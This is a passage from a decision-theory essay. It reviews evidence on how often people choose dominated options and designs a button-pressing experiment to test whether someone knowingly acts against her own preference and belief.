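
### An experiment on Ana's combination

Most of these studies test axioms about lotteries, which people can violate without being practically inconsistent. People who violate independence may care about more than the chances and the money, or may weigh risk in a way Buchak's theory allows. People who violate dominance usually haven't noticed that the option they chose is worse. When one option was plainly worse and only money was at stake, few people chose it. About one in ten of Birnbaum's students did when he split the chances, as did none of Tversky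 and Kahneman's 88 participants and none of the 112 in Bonn who saw plain lists.

To test Ana's combination directly, an experimenter would have to measure each part separately. She could, for example, have participants press a green or a blue button to determine whether they must wait 10 or 40 minutes before they can leave.

1. *The preference between outcomes.* Each participant first chooses directly between the two waits, knowing that this choice may count.
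2. *The means belief.* She learns that green leads to the short wait and blue to the long one. Just before she presses anything, she states which is which, and earns money for being right.
3. *Caring about nothing else.* In some rounds both buttons lead to the same wait, and the experimenter pays a few cents for pressing one of them. A participant who gives up the money to press blue evidently likes blue.
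4. *The preference between actions.* She says which button is the one to choose, and then presses one and confirms it. Her statement would reveal a judgement and her press a disposition, and asking her to confirm should catch slips of the finger.

Hardly anyone would press blue under these conditions, so the experimenter would need a way to tempt them. She could begin with many rounds in which blue led to the short wait, then swap the buttons and announce the change. Some participants would presumably keep pressing blue out of habit, even though they had just stated correctly where it led.

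The next screen would show each participant her own answers, without calling them a mistake. She could change her preference between the waits, her belief about the buttons, her claim not to care about colour, or the button she pressed, or she could leave everything as it was. Consistent participants should see the same screen, to show how often people change their answers just because someone asks. Half of the inconsistent participants would also read an explanation of the conflict. If they changed their answers no more often than the other half, seeing the answers side by side would be enough to prompt whatever corrections people make.

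The experimenter should then check the answers people give. Someone who says she would rather wait 40 minutes after all can choose between the waits again. Someone who says she likes blue can go back to the rounds with equal waits. If a participant changes nothing, the experimenter could offer to lock the blue button for the next round, as Ana's friend offered her a ticket for the express. A participant who accepts probably sees her choice as a bad habit, while one who refuses and presses blue again would be the closest match yet to the stubborn Ana.

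The experiment would have to be large, which is one reason to train the habit first. When none of 112 people does something, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.6%. If one person in a hundred pressed blue knowingly, finding 50 of them would take about 5,000 participants.
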